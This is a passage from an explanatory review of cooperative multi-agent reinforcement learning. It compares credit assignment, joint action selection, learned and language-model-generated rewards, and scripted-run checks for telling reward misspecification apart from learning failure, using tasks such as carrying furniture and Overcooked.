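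Even the successful agents learned erratically, because the value of dropping the key depends on a partner whose behaviour keeps changing. Malenfant and Richards added a correction for this to the learning rule. One form of the correction uses the partner's policy, and another, called self-correction, uses only the agent's own. Over 26,000 episodes, agents with and without a correction all reached fairly high success rates, but self-correction gave the steadiest results. In the version of the paper published in 2026, they also compared self-correction with LOLA, an established method that accounts for how a partner learns, which could solve the task but learned less steadily.

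Self-correction requires the designer to know which part of the reward is individual and which is collective. Both parts were useful in this task, since removing one made the agents less successful. Malenfant and Richards observe that shared rewards can produce lazy agents, while individual rewards can draw agents away from the team's objective. Their experiments used only two agents on a small grid, and they could not fully explain why the PPO-based methods kept failing.

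## The view that agents need a better way to choose actions together

A difference reward can measure how much a robot's action contributed, given what its partner did. But two robots turning a rod have to choose matching actions at the same time, without knowing what the other will do. Some researchers see this as the main obstacle to coordination, so they would keep the reward as it is and change how the agents learn or choose actions.

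### How a mediocre action comes to look best

The penalty game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, is a simple example of the problem. Two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same reward. For two robots with a rod, the actions could be to turn it left, keep pushing it forward or turn it right:

| | Partner turns left | Partner keeps pushing | Partner turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
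| Turn left | 10 | 0 | k |
| Keep pushing | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Turn right | k | 0 | 10 |

In this reading, the numbers are returns, so they include later rewards. Turning together leads to a delivery worth 10, even if the turn itself earns nothing. Pushing together earns 2 before the rod jams. If the robots try to turn in opposite directions, they damage the rod and receive k, a negative number.

Early in training, a robot's partner chooses roughly at random. Turning in either direction then returns (10 + k)/3 on average, and pushing returns 2/3, so pushing looks better whenever k is below −8. With k = −20, turning returns −3.3 on average. Each robot therefore learns to push. Once its partner pushes most of the time, pushing is its best choice, so the team is stuck in an equilibrium worth 2.

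Researchers call this *relative overgeneralisation*. The agents settle on a mediocre action because it does well on average against partners who have not yet learned to match the better one. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such agents as adapting too cautiously to each other's erratic behaviour. Settling on the mediocre action is a learning failure, because turning together has the highest return.

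The robot needs a partner that clearly prefers one direction, not just one that turns more often. If k is −20 and the partner turns left as often as it turns right, turning loses on average however often the partner turns. If the partner never turns right, turning left becomes the better choice once the partner turns left more than one time in six.

Agents also choose the safer option in larger tasks. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to push a heavy box that neither could move alone. Pushing it to a distant target earned 100 and to a nearer one earned 10, but the agents settled for the 10. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) likewise found that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available.

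### Why a better-informed critic is not enough

Many methods, including COMA, train agents with a centralised critic, which takes all the agents' observations and actions as input. This critic can learn that turning together is worth 10, so it might seem able to steer the robots towards turning.

Lyu and colleagues showed why it often does not, using the Climb Game, which is similar to the penalty game. The best pair of actions earns 11, but an agent that chooses its action from that pair can receive −30 if its partner chooses a different one. With a partner that acts at random, that action earns −6.3 on average, while a safer one earns 3.7.

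A centralised critic soon learns the correct value of every pair of actions. But each agent controls only its own action, so its policy learns from whichever pairs occur. While the partner is choosing at random, the best action leads to values of 11, −30 and 0 equally often, which again average −6.3. Lyu and colleagues proved that, once the critics are accurate for the agents' current policies, centralised and separate critics change those policies in the same way on average. In their experiments, both kinds of team settled on the safe action. A single controller that chose for both agents always found the best pair.

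Both kinds of critic also failed in the box-pushing task. Information about the best joint action does not help much if the agents rarely choose it together.

### Forgiving a partner's mistakes

One remedy is for each agent to give less weight to bad results while its partner is still learning. Nguyen and colleagues describe two ways to do this with Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate of an action's value a fraction α of the way towards each new result.

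*Hysteretic* learning uses α only when the result is better than expected. When the result is worse, it uses a smaller fraction, β. In the penalty game with k = −20 and a random partner, if β is a tenth of α, the estimates level off around 6.7 for turning and 1.7 for pushing. Turning has the higher estimate as long as β is less than 0.4 times α.

*Lenient* learning ignores some bad results completely. Each action in each situation has a "temperature" T, which starts high and falls as the agent tries that action. The agent ignores a worse-than-expected result with probability

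1 − e^(−KT)

where K is a constant. If K is 1, the agent ignores 95% of bad results when T is 3 and about 10% when T is 0.1. On average, ignoring 60% of them has the same effect as setting β to 0.4 times α, so the robots need to ignore more than that for turning to look better than pushing.

The leniency has to fade. A robot that ignored every bad result would rate both turns at 10 and have no reason to choose the one its partner favours. As it gives mismatches more weight, it can learn which turn works with this partner.

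Researchers have tested lenient learning on the grid-world transport task, where the item moves only if both agents choose the same direction. A mismatch carries no penalty but delays delivery. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, when an agent chooses the best action and its partner doesn't match it, the result is 5% below the agent's current estimate. An ordinary learner lowers its estimate a little every time its partner experiments, while a lenient one often leaves it unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues report that lenient learning with neural networks has solved this task.

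Lenient agents struggle when the reward itself is random, because they cannot easily tell bad luck from a partner's mistake. Suppose a shortcut over a wet floor gives a reward of 10, 0 or −20 with equal probability, whatever the partner does. The hysteretic learner would rate it at 6.7, the same as turning the rod, although its true average is −3.3.

Nguyen and colleagues tested four versions of the transport task with random rewards, some of them with rare outcomes. They compared ordinary, hysteretic and lenient learners with agents based on a theory of human decision-making. These agents remember past outcomes and give more weight to recent and frequent ones. They learned faster and coordinated better than the existing methods, so agents can improve coordination in ways other than forgiving a partner.

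### Carrying a television

In *A Cordial Sync*, Jain, Weihs and colleagues (2020) studied how agents choose actions together in a task called FurnMove. Two agents start out holding a television and carry it through a simulated living room until it is above a television stand. Each agent sees a small image from its own viewpoint and can exchange short messages with the other before acting.

An agent has 13 possible actions, but most pairs of actions are incompatible:

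| Type of action | Actions per agent | Compatible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Step ahead, turn left, turn right or wait | 4 | 7 (at least one agent waits) |
| Walk with the television in one of four directions | 4 | 4 (same direction) |
| Stand still and shift the television in one of four directions | 4 | 4 (same direction) |
| Rotate the television | 1 | 1 |

Only 16 of the 169 possible action pairs (9.5%) are compatible. If the agents choose any other pair, nothing moves. A compatible pair can also fail if it would cause a collision or leave an agent more than 0.76 metres from the television.

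At each step, each agent receives:

- **+1** if the television is closer to the goal, in a straight line, than at any earlier point in the episode
- **−0.01** for the step
- **−0.02** if its action fails

This progress reward counts only new closest distances, so the agents receive no reward for rotating the television, walking round it or turning to face the same way. The discount factor is 0.99, and an episode lasts at most 250 steps.

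### The limits of independent choice

Jain and colleagues argue that agents struggle with such tasks partly because they choose their actions independently, even after exchanging messages. Each agent assigns a probability to each of its actions and then picks one at random using those probabilities. The probability of any pair of actions is therefore one agent's probability multiplied by the other's.

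Suppose two robots should always move in the same direction, left half the time and right half the time. If each chooses independently with equal odds, they both go left 25% of the time, both go right 25% of the time and mismatch the other 50%. No pair of independent choices can produce 50% left together and 50% right together. Independent choices always give a table of joint probabilities with *rank one*, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The table for the coordinated behavior has rank two.

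Jain and colleagues show the effect of this limit in a game of rock-paper-scissors. Two agents play as a team against an opponent who knows how likely each agent is to choose each move, and the team loses automatically if the two choose differently. If they could choose together, they would break even by playing each matching pair a third of the time. If they choose independently, the best they can do is an average of −0.657, where −1 is a certain loss.

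The team needs to be unpredictable in that game because it has an opponent, but a purely cooperative task doesn't require this. Suppose the agents use a shared random draw to choose among several plans. Their expected return is the average over those plans, so at least one plan does as well as the average, and they could follow it every time. The rank-one limit therefore leaves the best possible return in FurnMove unchanged, but it makes learning harder, because the agents have to try different actions and most of the actions they try independently will clash.

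### Shared sampling and a coordination loss

Jain and colleagues introduced two remedies. The first, called SYNC, lets agents make a random choice together without a central controller:

1. The agents exchange messages.
2. Each agent uses the same function to convert the messages into probabilities for a set of numbered strategies.
3. Each draws a strategy using the same stream of random numbers, so they all draw the same one.
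4. Each agent then chooses an action from its own policy for that strategy.

In the left-or-right example, both robots could go left under strategy 1 and right under strategy 2. The robots would try each direction half the time and never clash.

The second remedy, CORDIAL, is a coordination loss, a quantity that training tries to reduce alongside its main objective of increasing the return. For two agents, it is

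−β × (sum of the logarithms of the compatible pairs' probabilities) / (number of compatible pairs)

β sets the strength of the loss, which is lowest when the agents spread their choices evenly over the compatible pairs. The loss replaces a standard term that encourages each agent to keep trying all its actions. Jain and colleagues reduced β from 1 to 0.01 over the first 5,000 of 500,000 training episodes, so the loss had the most influence early on.

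Calculating the loss requires a list of compatible action pairs, which gives the agents extra knowledge about the task. But the list only specifies which actions the agents can carry out together, not which ones will help them deliver the television.

The table gives success rates in rooms the agents had not seen during training. In the grid version, the agents receive a map of their surroundings instead of camera images.

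| How the agents choose | Two agents, images | Two agents, grid | Three agents, grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, without messages | 16.4% | 48.4% | not reported |
| Independently, with messages | 32.8% | 69.4% | 0% |
| Shared sampling and coordination loss | 58.7% | 76.2% | 57.8% |
| One controller for the whole team | 64.8% | 81.8% | 35.2% |

With images, messages doubled two agents' success rate, and the two remedies raised it by another 26 percentage points. The remedies also cut the probability that the agents assigned to incompatible pairs from 65% to 31%.

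Shared sampling accounted for most of the gain. Without the coordination loss, it raised the success rate from 32.8% to 48.8%. Adding the loss to independent agents reduced their success rate to 9.9%. In the left-or-right example, independent agents can choose the two matching pairs equally often only if each goes left half the time, but then they clash in half their attempts, which may explain the drop.

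The agents needed few strategies. With two, they succeeded 50.2% of the time, and with four they did nearly as well as with 13.

The single controller learned a preparatory move without a reward for it. Its most common actions suggest that one agent would wait with the television while the other turned to face the same way, and then they would move it together. In one recorded episode, agents that chose actions independently got stuck in a narrow corridor. Agents with shared sampling started from the same position and delivered the television in 186 steps.

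An earlier task, FurnLift, required much less coordination because the agents could move independently and had to act together only to lift the television at the end. Shared sampling did not significantly change the success rate, which was 42.3% with it and 44.9% for independent agents, but it reduced failed attempts to lift from 8.9 to 4.9 per episode. Choosing actions together appears to matter most when agents have to coordinate throughout a task, as they do when carrying a rod.

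### Three agents and the role of the reward

Adding a third agent to FurnMove raises the number of joint actions to 2,197, of which only 2.1% are compatible. In the grid version, independent agents that exchanged messages never succeeded. The single controller also did worse than agents with shared sampling, probably because it had to learn a separate output for every joint action. Its final layer had over 1.1 million parameters, compared with about 87,000 for shared sampling with 13 strategies.

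The results were similar with camera images. Shared sampling succeeded 23.2% of the time and the single controller 12.4%. The independent agents never succeeded, although Jain and colleagues stopped training them early because they were making no progress.

In the three-agent setup, the agents learned nothing for about the first 500,000 episodes, so Jain and colleagues doubled the positive rewards for every method. This may have helped the teams start learning, but it does not explain the differences between methods, because all of them used the doubled rewards.

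All the two-agent methods used the same reward, so the gains from shared sampling are good evidence of a learning failure. But Jain and colleagues did not test different types of reward, so their results cannot show whether independent agents would have done as well with a reward for facing the same way, or whether shared sampling would still work without the progress reward. Even the single controller failed in 35% of episodes with images and 18% on the grid, and the results do not fully explain these failures. Better information about the room evidently helped, but a reward based on straight-line distance could also have contributed to the failures.

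Shared sampling also depends on agents learning to send useful messages. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) compared learned messages with ones designed by researchers in a task where the agents' movements were partly coupled. Agents scored 0.56 with learned messages and 0.37 higher with designed ones. With a centralised critic, the gap was 0.45. The paper concludes that sharing a critic changes how agents receive credit but does not help them find a way to communicate.

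### Pushing a package

More recent work has compared ways of training a team in VMAS, a simulator for groups of robots moving in two dimensions. In its Transport task, agents push a package that can be too heavy for one agent to move. Son and colleagues sped up learning in this task by adjusting the agents' exploration budgets while still rewarding progress.

Bettini, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2022), in *VMAS*, compared four versions of PPO, which differ in what the agents share:

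- **IPPO** gives each agent a policy and a critic that use only its own observations. All the agents share one set of network weights, so they learn from each other's experience.
- **HetIPPO** is the same, but each agent has its own weights.
- **MAPPO** keeps separate decisions but uses a centralised critic.
- **CPPO** treats the team as a single agent, with one controller and one critic.

They trained each version ten times, with 24 million steps per run, on four tasks:

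| Method | Transport | Give Way | Balance | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | Solved | Failed | Solved | Failed |
| HetIPPO | Failed | Solved | Solved | Failed |
| MAPPO | Failed | Failed | Solved | Failed |
| CPPO | Failed | Solved | Solved | Failed |

Only IPPO learned the best policy in Transport. Bettini and colleagues attribute this to the size of a centralised network's input. This input combines every agent's observations, and there are so many possible combinations that the team rarely encounters the same one twice. A network that receives only one agent's observations gets similar inputs much more often.

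This explanation does not account for why HetIPPO, which has no centralised network, also fell short. HetIPPO differs from IPPO only in that its agents do not share weights, so learning from each other's experience may have mattered too. Temesgen, Boelter and Gini (2025) proposed experiments in *Hierarchical and Heterogeneous MARL for Coordinated Multi-Robot Box-Pushing Environment* to find out why IPPO does better than MAPPO, but had not yet run them.

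Sharing weights was a disadvantage in Give Way, where two agents meet in a narrow passage and one has to move aside before either can reach its goal. Only one agent should make this preparatory move, but agents with the same weights tend to behave alike, which makes it hard for one to yield while the other goes ahead. HetIPPO and CPPO solved the task because their agents could learn different roles.

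Other studies have found drawbacks to centralised critics. Lyu and colleagues proved that such critics make policy updates at least as variable as separate critics do, assuming both have learned accurate values. In a task where agents had to catch a moving target at the same moment, teams with a centralised critic fell further behind those with separate critics as the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12. In *CAMAR* (2025), which tested agents finding routes past one another, one method's success rate rose from 26% to 44% when each agent had its own centralised critic instead of a shared one, but a fully independent version did better.

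Centralised critics do help in some tasks. *BenchMARL* (2023) compared methods on three VMAS tasks and found that the methods with centralised critics performed best overall. One of the three tasks was Balance, which all four methods had solved in the earlier tests.

Results in one kind of task don't reliably predict results in another. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) found that many methods that excel in StarCraft battles and simulated football can do worse than standard methods when agents have no opponents and only have to cooperate.

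Of the four tasks Bettini and colleagues tested, Wheel is the most similar to turning a rod. Agents have to spin a bar fixed at its centre until it reaches a target speed. A heavy bar requires several agents, with some pushing on each side. None of the four methods solved the task, and all earned less reward than a simple hand-written rule. Better behaviour would therefore have earned more under the same reward, so this was a learning failure, and none of these ways of sharing information could overcome it.

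## The view that rewards should be learned or generated instead of written by hand

A reward can describe a task accurately and still be hard to learn from, as in Wheel. Some researchers therefore want two rewards, one to score the team's behaviour and another to train the team. The designer writes the scoring reward, and an algorithm searches for the training reward that leads to the highest score.

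The argument starts from the agents' limits. Suppose the rod team earns 1 for each cell gained, γ is 0.99, and the team plans only four moves ahead. When it is in front of the doorway with its rod crosswise, it can earn 1 by driving on and jamming. Turning the rod takes all four moves and earns nothing, so the team drives on. A team that planned six moves ahead would turn, because its plan would include the first two cells gained afterwards.

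The designer can add 0.3 for each move that turns the rod towards the end-on position and subtract 0.3 for each move that turns it back. The four turns then earn 1.18, more than driving on, so the short-sighted team turns the rod and delivers it. A team that planned further ahead would not need the extra reward. The best training reward therefore depends on the agents as well as the task, so a designer who considers only the task may miss it.

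### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set out this idea for single agents. Their framework evaluates an agent by a score comparable to an animal's reproductive success, and the problem is to find the internal reward that leads to the highest score.

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, extended the problem to teams. Each agent i receives its own internal reward rᵢ and acts to maximise it. Write U(h) for the team's true score over a history h, the record of everything that the agents observed and did. The best internal rewards are those that maximise

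E[U(h) | agents 1 to n act on r₁, …, rₙ]

where E is the average over the histories that such a team produces. If the team's own reward is among the candidates, the best choice can never score lower than using that reward for everyone. But this ignores the cost of the search. Liu and colleagues therefore asked whether agents do better by spending part of a fixed amount of computing time on improving their rewards or by spending all of it on planning.

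Each of their agents has two parts. A planner simulates possible futures and picks the action that promises the most internal reward. An outer loop then estimates how a small change in the internal reward would affect the team's true score, and adjusts the reward in the direction that raises it. The internal reward is

rᵢ = team reward + βᵢ × novelty of agent i's location

Novelty is close to 0 if the agent has been there recently and close to 1 otherwise. The outer loop learns the weight βᵢ, which can be negative. In JIM, the designer had to choose the weight on novelty by hand.

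Liu and colleagues tried this with two agents on two grids. In Food-Shelter, the team earns a reward of 1 for each item of food and loses reward while its shelter is broken. The shelter breaks with probability 0.3 at each step, so one agent should stay to repair it while the other fetches food. In Pursuit, the agents earn a reward of 1 for trapping a moving prey in a corner, which neither can do alone.

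Agents with learned rewards scored higher in both tasks at every level of computing time tested. In Food-Shelter, one agent usually learned a slightly positive weight and explored, while the other learned a slightly negative one and stayed near the shelter. When the researchers added an action for standing still, food gatherers in one setting wasted 1,113 of their 5,000 steps on it with the plain team reward, compared with 185 with learned rewards. In Pursuit, which has no separate roles, a single learned reward for both agents worked better than a separate reward for each.

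The learned rewards helped by compensating for weak planning. With the deepest planning tested in Food-Shelter, agents that used the plain team reward divided the work at least as well as those with learned rewards. The agents also had a perfect model of how the grid worked and could see all of it, whereas few robots can see their whole environment.

### Learning a reward from ranked episodes

Liu and colleagues adjusted only one number per agent. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, train a neural network to produce the whole reward. Their method replaces a reward that arrives rarely with one that arrives at every step, and it repeats the following procedure:

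1. The agents train for a while on the current learned reward, and ARMS stores short segments of their episodes.
2. It draws pairs of segments and checks which one earned an agent more of the original reward.
3. It adjusts the network so that the learned rewards in the better segment add up to more.
4. The agents resume training on the adjusted reward.

If R(A) and R(B) are the learned totals for two segments, the network's predicted probability that A is the better one is

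e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

A lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%. Training raises the probability given to the segment that earned more.

Abboud and Gal chose this method because a learned reward preserves the team's equilibria if it ranks every possible episode in the same order as the original reward. The equilibria are preserved because each agent's best responses to its partners stay the same. Potential-based shaping has a similar guarantee, but the ranking guarantee holds only in deterministic environments.

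A learned reward can rank outcomes in the same order as the original and still change which action is best. If the original reward is 0 for a damaged rod, 1 for a rod left at the doorway and 10 for a delivery, a learned reward of 0, 9 and 10 ranks these outcomes identically. If an attempt to turn the rod delivers it half the time and damages it otherwise, the attempt earns an average reward of 5 in both cases. Attempting the turn is therefore better than leaving the rod at the doorway under the original reward, which gives 1 for leaving it, but worse under the learned reward, which gives 9. In practice, ARMS also matches the order only approximately, from segments of 16 steps.

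Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a 20 by 20 grid where 8, 16 or 32 agents had to keep reaching new goals without blocking one another. A route planner marked waypoints on each agent's path. Each step onto a waypoint added 0.01 to an agent's reward, but the agent received the accumulated reward only every 10, 20 or 30 steps, so the progress reward was delayed rather than terminal. The table shows the total reward that 16 agents using IPPO collected during training. The middle column uses potential-based shaping with distance to the goal.

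| Delay in steps | No shaping | Distance-based shaping | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

ARMS had no advantage when the reward arrived without delay, as Abboud and Gal expected.

These totals are misleading, however. With the exploration setting used for the table, the 16 agents trained with ARMS and a 20-step delay together reached about one goal in every two episodes of 256 steps. They had learned to move back and forth, stepping onto a waypoint half the time. Walking along the path would have earned a reward on every step, so the agents had failed to learn a behaviour that would have earned more reward. Abboud and Gal attribute this to a feedback loop in which the agents produce repetitive episodes, from which the network learns nothing about better behaviour.

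Much stronger exploration raised the number of goals reached to about eight per episode, though it could also lower the total reward. Choosing between the two teams by reward alone might therefore have favored the one that reached fewer goals. In tests on 50 new maps, teams of 32 trained with ARMS and strong exploration had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 6.6 for distance-based shaping and 7.8 without shaping. But Abboud and Gal report the number of goals reached only for ARMS, so it is unclear whether their method helped agents reach more goals.

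### Reward programs written by a language model

Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, judge rewards by the finished task. They have a language model write each candidate reward as a short computer program:

1. The model receives a description of the task and of the data available from the simulator, and writes four programs.
2. An automatic check rejects programs that crash, behave randomly or produce unlimited rewards. The model can try to repair those that fail to run.
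3. For each remaining program, MAPPO trains a new team on the task's own reward plus the program's rewards.
4. The search scores each team on the task's own reward alone and keeps the best program.
5. The model receives the scores and some measurements of the agents' behaviour, and writes four more programs.

The measurements include how unevenly the program rewarded the two agents and how closely the agents' actions depended on each other. The model uses these measurements to revise its programs, but they do not affect which program is selected.

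The test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn a reward of 20 for each soup they deliver within 200 steps. The game's own reward gives nothing for passing an ingredient to a partner. The table shows the average delivery reward per episode.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | No generated program | Best of first four | Best of second four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Little space | 148 | 180 | 188 |
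| Forced Coordination | Ingredients must change hands | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | Cooks block a circular corridor | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is closer to different supplies | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The largest proportional gains came in the two kitchens where coordination was hardest. Urgun and Gungor report that deliveries in Coordination Ring rose nearly 12-fold, from 0.15 to 7.65. The 0.15 is probably a misprint for 0.65, since a rise from 0.15 would be 51-fold, and 0.15 deliveries would earn a reward of 3, not the reported 13. The reward also rose about 12-fold, which is consistent with 0.65.

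Some of the improvement may be luck. The search trained up to eight teams per kitchen and reported the best of each four. The published margins of error cover variation between test episodes, but not between training runs. Even if four programs were equally good, the best of four runs would score about one standard deviation above the mean on average. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 to 153, but it could explain much of the gain in Cramped Room. The experiment also did not include a reward written by a human expert for comparison.

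These programs do not have to take the potential-based form, so they can change which policy is best. The search guards against this by testing the programs. It would reject one that rewarded the cooks for hoarding onions if the model had also written one that led to more soup.

### Asking a model which agent contributed more

A language model can also judge the agents directly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MARS-RA*, use a multimodal model, which accepts both images and text, to assign credit. The method works as follows:

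1. It shows the model what two robots' cameras see and asks which robot is contributing more to the team.
2. It asks again with the images in reverse order, because models can favour one position.
3. It repeats this for every pair. Four robots make six pairs and require 12 comparisons.
4. It finds the set of scores that best explains the answers, using the same formula as ARMS.
5. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses each robot's share as its potential.

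If one of two robots scores 1 higher than the other, their potentials are 0.73 and 0.27. If they then swap places, the first loses about 0.46 times a weight the designer chooses, and the second gains the same amount.

Because the potentials always add up to 1, this shaping rewards a robot for contributing more than its teammates, not for bringing the team closer to its goal. If both rod carriers turn the rod correctly, the fair answer is a tie, so each keeps a potential of 0.5 and receives almost no shaping reward for the turn.

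Wang and colleagues built three tasks with robots that could leave when their batteries ran out and return later. Two robots had to pass through a doorway without colliding, three had to herd sheep into another room, and four had to collect balls. Robots trained with MAPPO and the additional potential-based rewards succeeded in 52% of episodes on the doorway task, 68% on herding and 46% on ball collection. The other methods all stayed below 50% on every task, and COMA and QMIX learned no meaningful cooperation. Wang and colleagues also transferred the doorway policy to two real robots, which succeeded in 16 of 25 runs.

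Asking the model to score each robot from 0 to 1 made learning unstable, and asking it for comparisons instead worked better. In Overcooked, where objectives are more explicit, the two approaches performed about equally well.

The method depends on the model's judgement, and more accurate models produced more successful teams. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which Wang and colleagues used in the main experiments, matched a hand-written detailed reward in more than 70% of comparisons. It made most of its mistakes when all the robots were facing a wall. More comparisons can average out random errors, but if the model consistently picks the wrong robot, the extra comparisons only make the wrong scores more certain.

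### Keeping an imperfect reward out of the final objective

A generated reward can help agents explore even if it favours the wrong behaviour. In *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025) propose MATE, which keeps these assistance rewards separate from the true reward. Each agent learns one policy for each assistance reward and another for the true reward. A controller, trained only on the true reward, picks which policy to follow at each step. All the policies learn from shared experience, so a policy that rarely wins can still learn from battles another policy won.

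CMAE keeps its exploration bonus separate from its target policies for a similar reason. In MATE, however, the assistance policies can remain part of the final behaviour. The rod team could follow a turning policy at the doorway and a driving policy afterwards. Each robot has its own controller, though, so the two robots would still have to switch policies at the same time.

Yang and colleagues tested MATE in a StarCraft battle of three marines against three. The true reward was 1 for a win, and the assistance reward was based only on damage to the enemy, not on survival. Agents trained on the assistance reward, alone or mixed with the true one, won about half their battles. The true reward alone was too sparse for agents to learn a good policy. Agents trained with MATE won close to 100% of their battles, as did those trained with IRAT, an earlier method that also trains separate policies.

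Yang and colleagues show that MATE converges to the best policy when combined with Q-learning that stores a separate estimate for every state and action. Learning can still be slow, because the controller needs some wins before it can identify useful policies.

### When every agent learns its own shaping

Learned rewards do not always help. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, gave three agents the task of covering three landmarks without colliding. Each agent trained its policy together with a small network that generated additional rewards from the agent's own observations. Akella compared these agents with IPPO and MAPPO, which used only simple hand-written bonuses.

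| Method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned individual shaping | −24.20 | 0.89 |
| IPPO | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| MAPPO, with a centralised critic | 1.92 | 0.27 |

Akella gives three reasons for the poor result. Each agent's partners keep changing their policies, so the effects of its own actions change during training. To work out its own contribution, an agent would also have to consider a number of joint actions that grows exponentially with team size. With five actions each, two partners have 25 combinations and nine have almost 2 million. Finally, a reward based only on what one agent can see may encourage behaviour that does not help the team.

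The comparison with MAPPO is hard to interpret. Akella describes an environment reward that consists only of penalties for distance and collisions, so it cannot be positive. MAPPO's reward of 1.92 must therefore include bonuses, yet its agents covered the fewest landmarks. Akella suggests that they had learned better positions overall, but the difference could also come from how the rewards were counted. Compared with IPPO, learned shaping added 1,617 parameters per agent and brought no measurable benefit.

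Akella's evidence is too narrow to support the paper's conclusion that tasks requiring close coordination need centralised training, since it comes from one task, one type of reward network and three training runs per method. Liu and colleagues' agents also learned their own rewards without communicating, and did better than agents with a common reward. Unlike Akella's agents, they had a separate outer loop that adjusted each internal reward according to the team's true score. Without such a check, a network can learn to produce rewards that have little to do with the task.

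### What the outer loop needs

An outer loop still requires a person to define the true score. This is usually easier than writing a training reward, because the score only has to measure the outcome of a finished episode. For the rod team, the designer could count deliveries without knowing that the rod has to turn.

But if a search compares generated programs by counting deliveries, and four programs all lead to 0 deliveries, they tie and the count gives no basis for keeping one over another. ARMS would have the same problem with a terminal reward, because every segment would tie until the first delivery, and a team driving at random would almost never make one. Urgun and Gungor's experiments do not test this case, because the team without a generated program earned some reward in every kitchen.

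A language model may avoid the problem by predicting from the task description that the rod should turn. One of its first programs might then lead to a delivery, and the search could improve on that program. The crucial idea, to reward turning, would then come from the model's prior knowledge, much as it would come from the designer of a handwritten reward.

The designer could instead score progress, which gives the search a useful signal from the start. But if that score is the discounted progress reward at γ = 0.75, jamming the rod scores higher than delivering it, so the search would favour training rewards that teach the team to jam it.

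## Whether a better learner would fix the failure

A stronger learner trained on the same reward should find the missing steps if the team is failing because of poor learning. But if the reward is misspecified, the stronger learner should collect more reward while doing the task no better, or worse.

Researchers who try to improve exploration, or how agents choose actions together, assume that the fault lies in learning, since their methods leave the reward unchanged. If adding rewards for preparatory steps fixes the failure, the designer still can't tell whether the fault was in the learning or the original reward, because the added rewards can both speed up learning and change which policy is best.

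In practice, one learner can be called stronger than another if it reaches a higher return under the same reward. The designer can then check whether deliveries rise along with the return. Longer training does not guarantee a stronger learner. In the StarCraft tests by Nimonkar and colleagues, MASER and LAGMA took 16 hours per training run but did far worse than ICRL, which took three at most.

A rising return can mislead for a while, because under the progress reward a team that goes from wandering to jamming raises its return without delivering anything.

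### Scoring a scripted run

A designer can often tell the two faults apart without a better learner:

1. Write a program that makes the agents do the task in the wanted way, or have people steer them.
2. Run the script and the trained team from the same starting positions, often enough to average out chance.
3. Add up the rewards for each, with every penalty and with the discount factor used in training.
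4. Compare the two returns.

If the script earns a higher return than the trained team, the team has failed to learn a better policy. If the trained team earns more, its behaviour scores higher under the reward than the script's does.

Suppose the rod team has learned to jam under the progress reward, while the script turns the rod at the doorway. At γ = 0.99, the script earns a discounted return of 4.79 and the team earns 2.97. At γ = 0.75, the script earns 2.16 and the team earns 2.31, so the reward is misspecified because it favors jamming. Without discounting, the script earns 5 and the team earns 3 in both cases, so a designer who skipped the discounting would blame the learner at γ = 0.75 for a fault in the reward.

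A poorly written script can lead the designer to blame the reward wrongly. At γ = 0.85, a script that turns the rod at the start gets a return of 1.94, which is less than the 2.57 from jamming, but a script that turns it at the doorway gets 2.82. The designer should therefore try to improve the script before blaming the reward.

Bettini and colleagues made this kind of comparison in the Wheel task, where a simple hand-written rule earned more than any of their four trained teams. A rule used in such a comparison should rely only on what the agents can observe, because otherwise it may earn more by using information that training could not give them.

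The reward may still be flawed even if the script wins, because some third behaviour may earn more. When only positive progress is rewarded and γ = 0.99, a script that delivers the rod earns more than jamming, but moving back and forth forever earns even more, about 50. It therefore helps to script a few suspected bad behaviours too. This matters most with a weak learner, which may behave well only because it has not yet found the flaw.

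### Moving furniture without a progress reward

In *GRIDTOPIX*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2021) removed the progress reward from FurnMove, a task in which two agents carry a television. Agents trained on camera images delivered the television in 58.4% of episodes when training included that reward and in 0.8% when it did not.

Besides a reward of 1 for delivery, the remaining "terminal" reward still included penalties of 0.01 for each step and 0.02 for a failed action. It also included a penalty of 0.1, which the main text describes as a penalty for both agents doing nothing and the appendix lists as "failed coordination".

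Before the agents make their first delivery, these penalties teach them to give up on moving the television. At a discount factor of 0.99, a team that uses up all 250 steps without a failed action gets a return of −0.92. Agents choosing at random pick incompatible actions about 90% of the time, and the penalty for failed actions alone lowers their return to about −2.6. They can avoid most of that loss by having one agent turn on the spot while the other waits.

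The trained teams' behaviour is consistent with this. Agents without the progress reward assigned 15% of their probability to incompatible actions, compared with 31% for agents that had it. But they hardly ever delivered the television, which ended an average of 3.4 metres from its target.

Jain and colleagues suspected that the agents were struggling to learn to see and to plan at the same time. As an agent's interpretation of its images changes, its plans have to change too. The researchers separated the two problems:

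1. They built a grid version of the rooms in which every step corresponds to a step in the visual world.
2. They trained agents there on the terminal reward. These agents received a map showing the furniture, the free space and their partner, so they needed very little visual skill.
3. They placed new agents in the visual world and trained them to choose the actions that the grid agents would have chosen in the same situation.
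4. At first the new agents mostly followed the grid agents' actions. Over time they acted increasingly on their own choices, so that they also learned to recover from their own mistakes.

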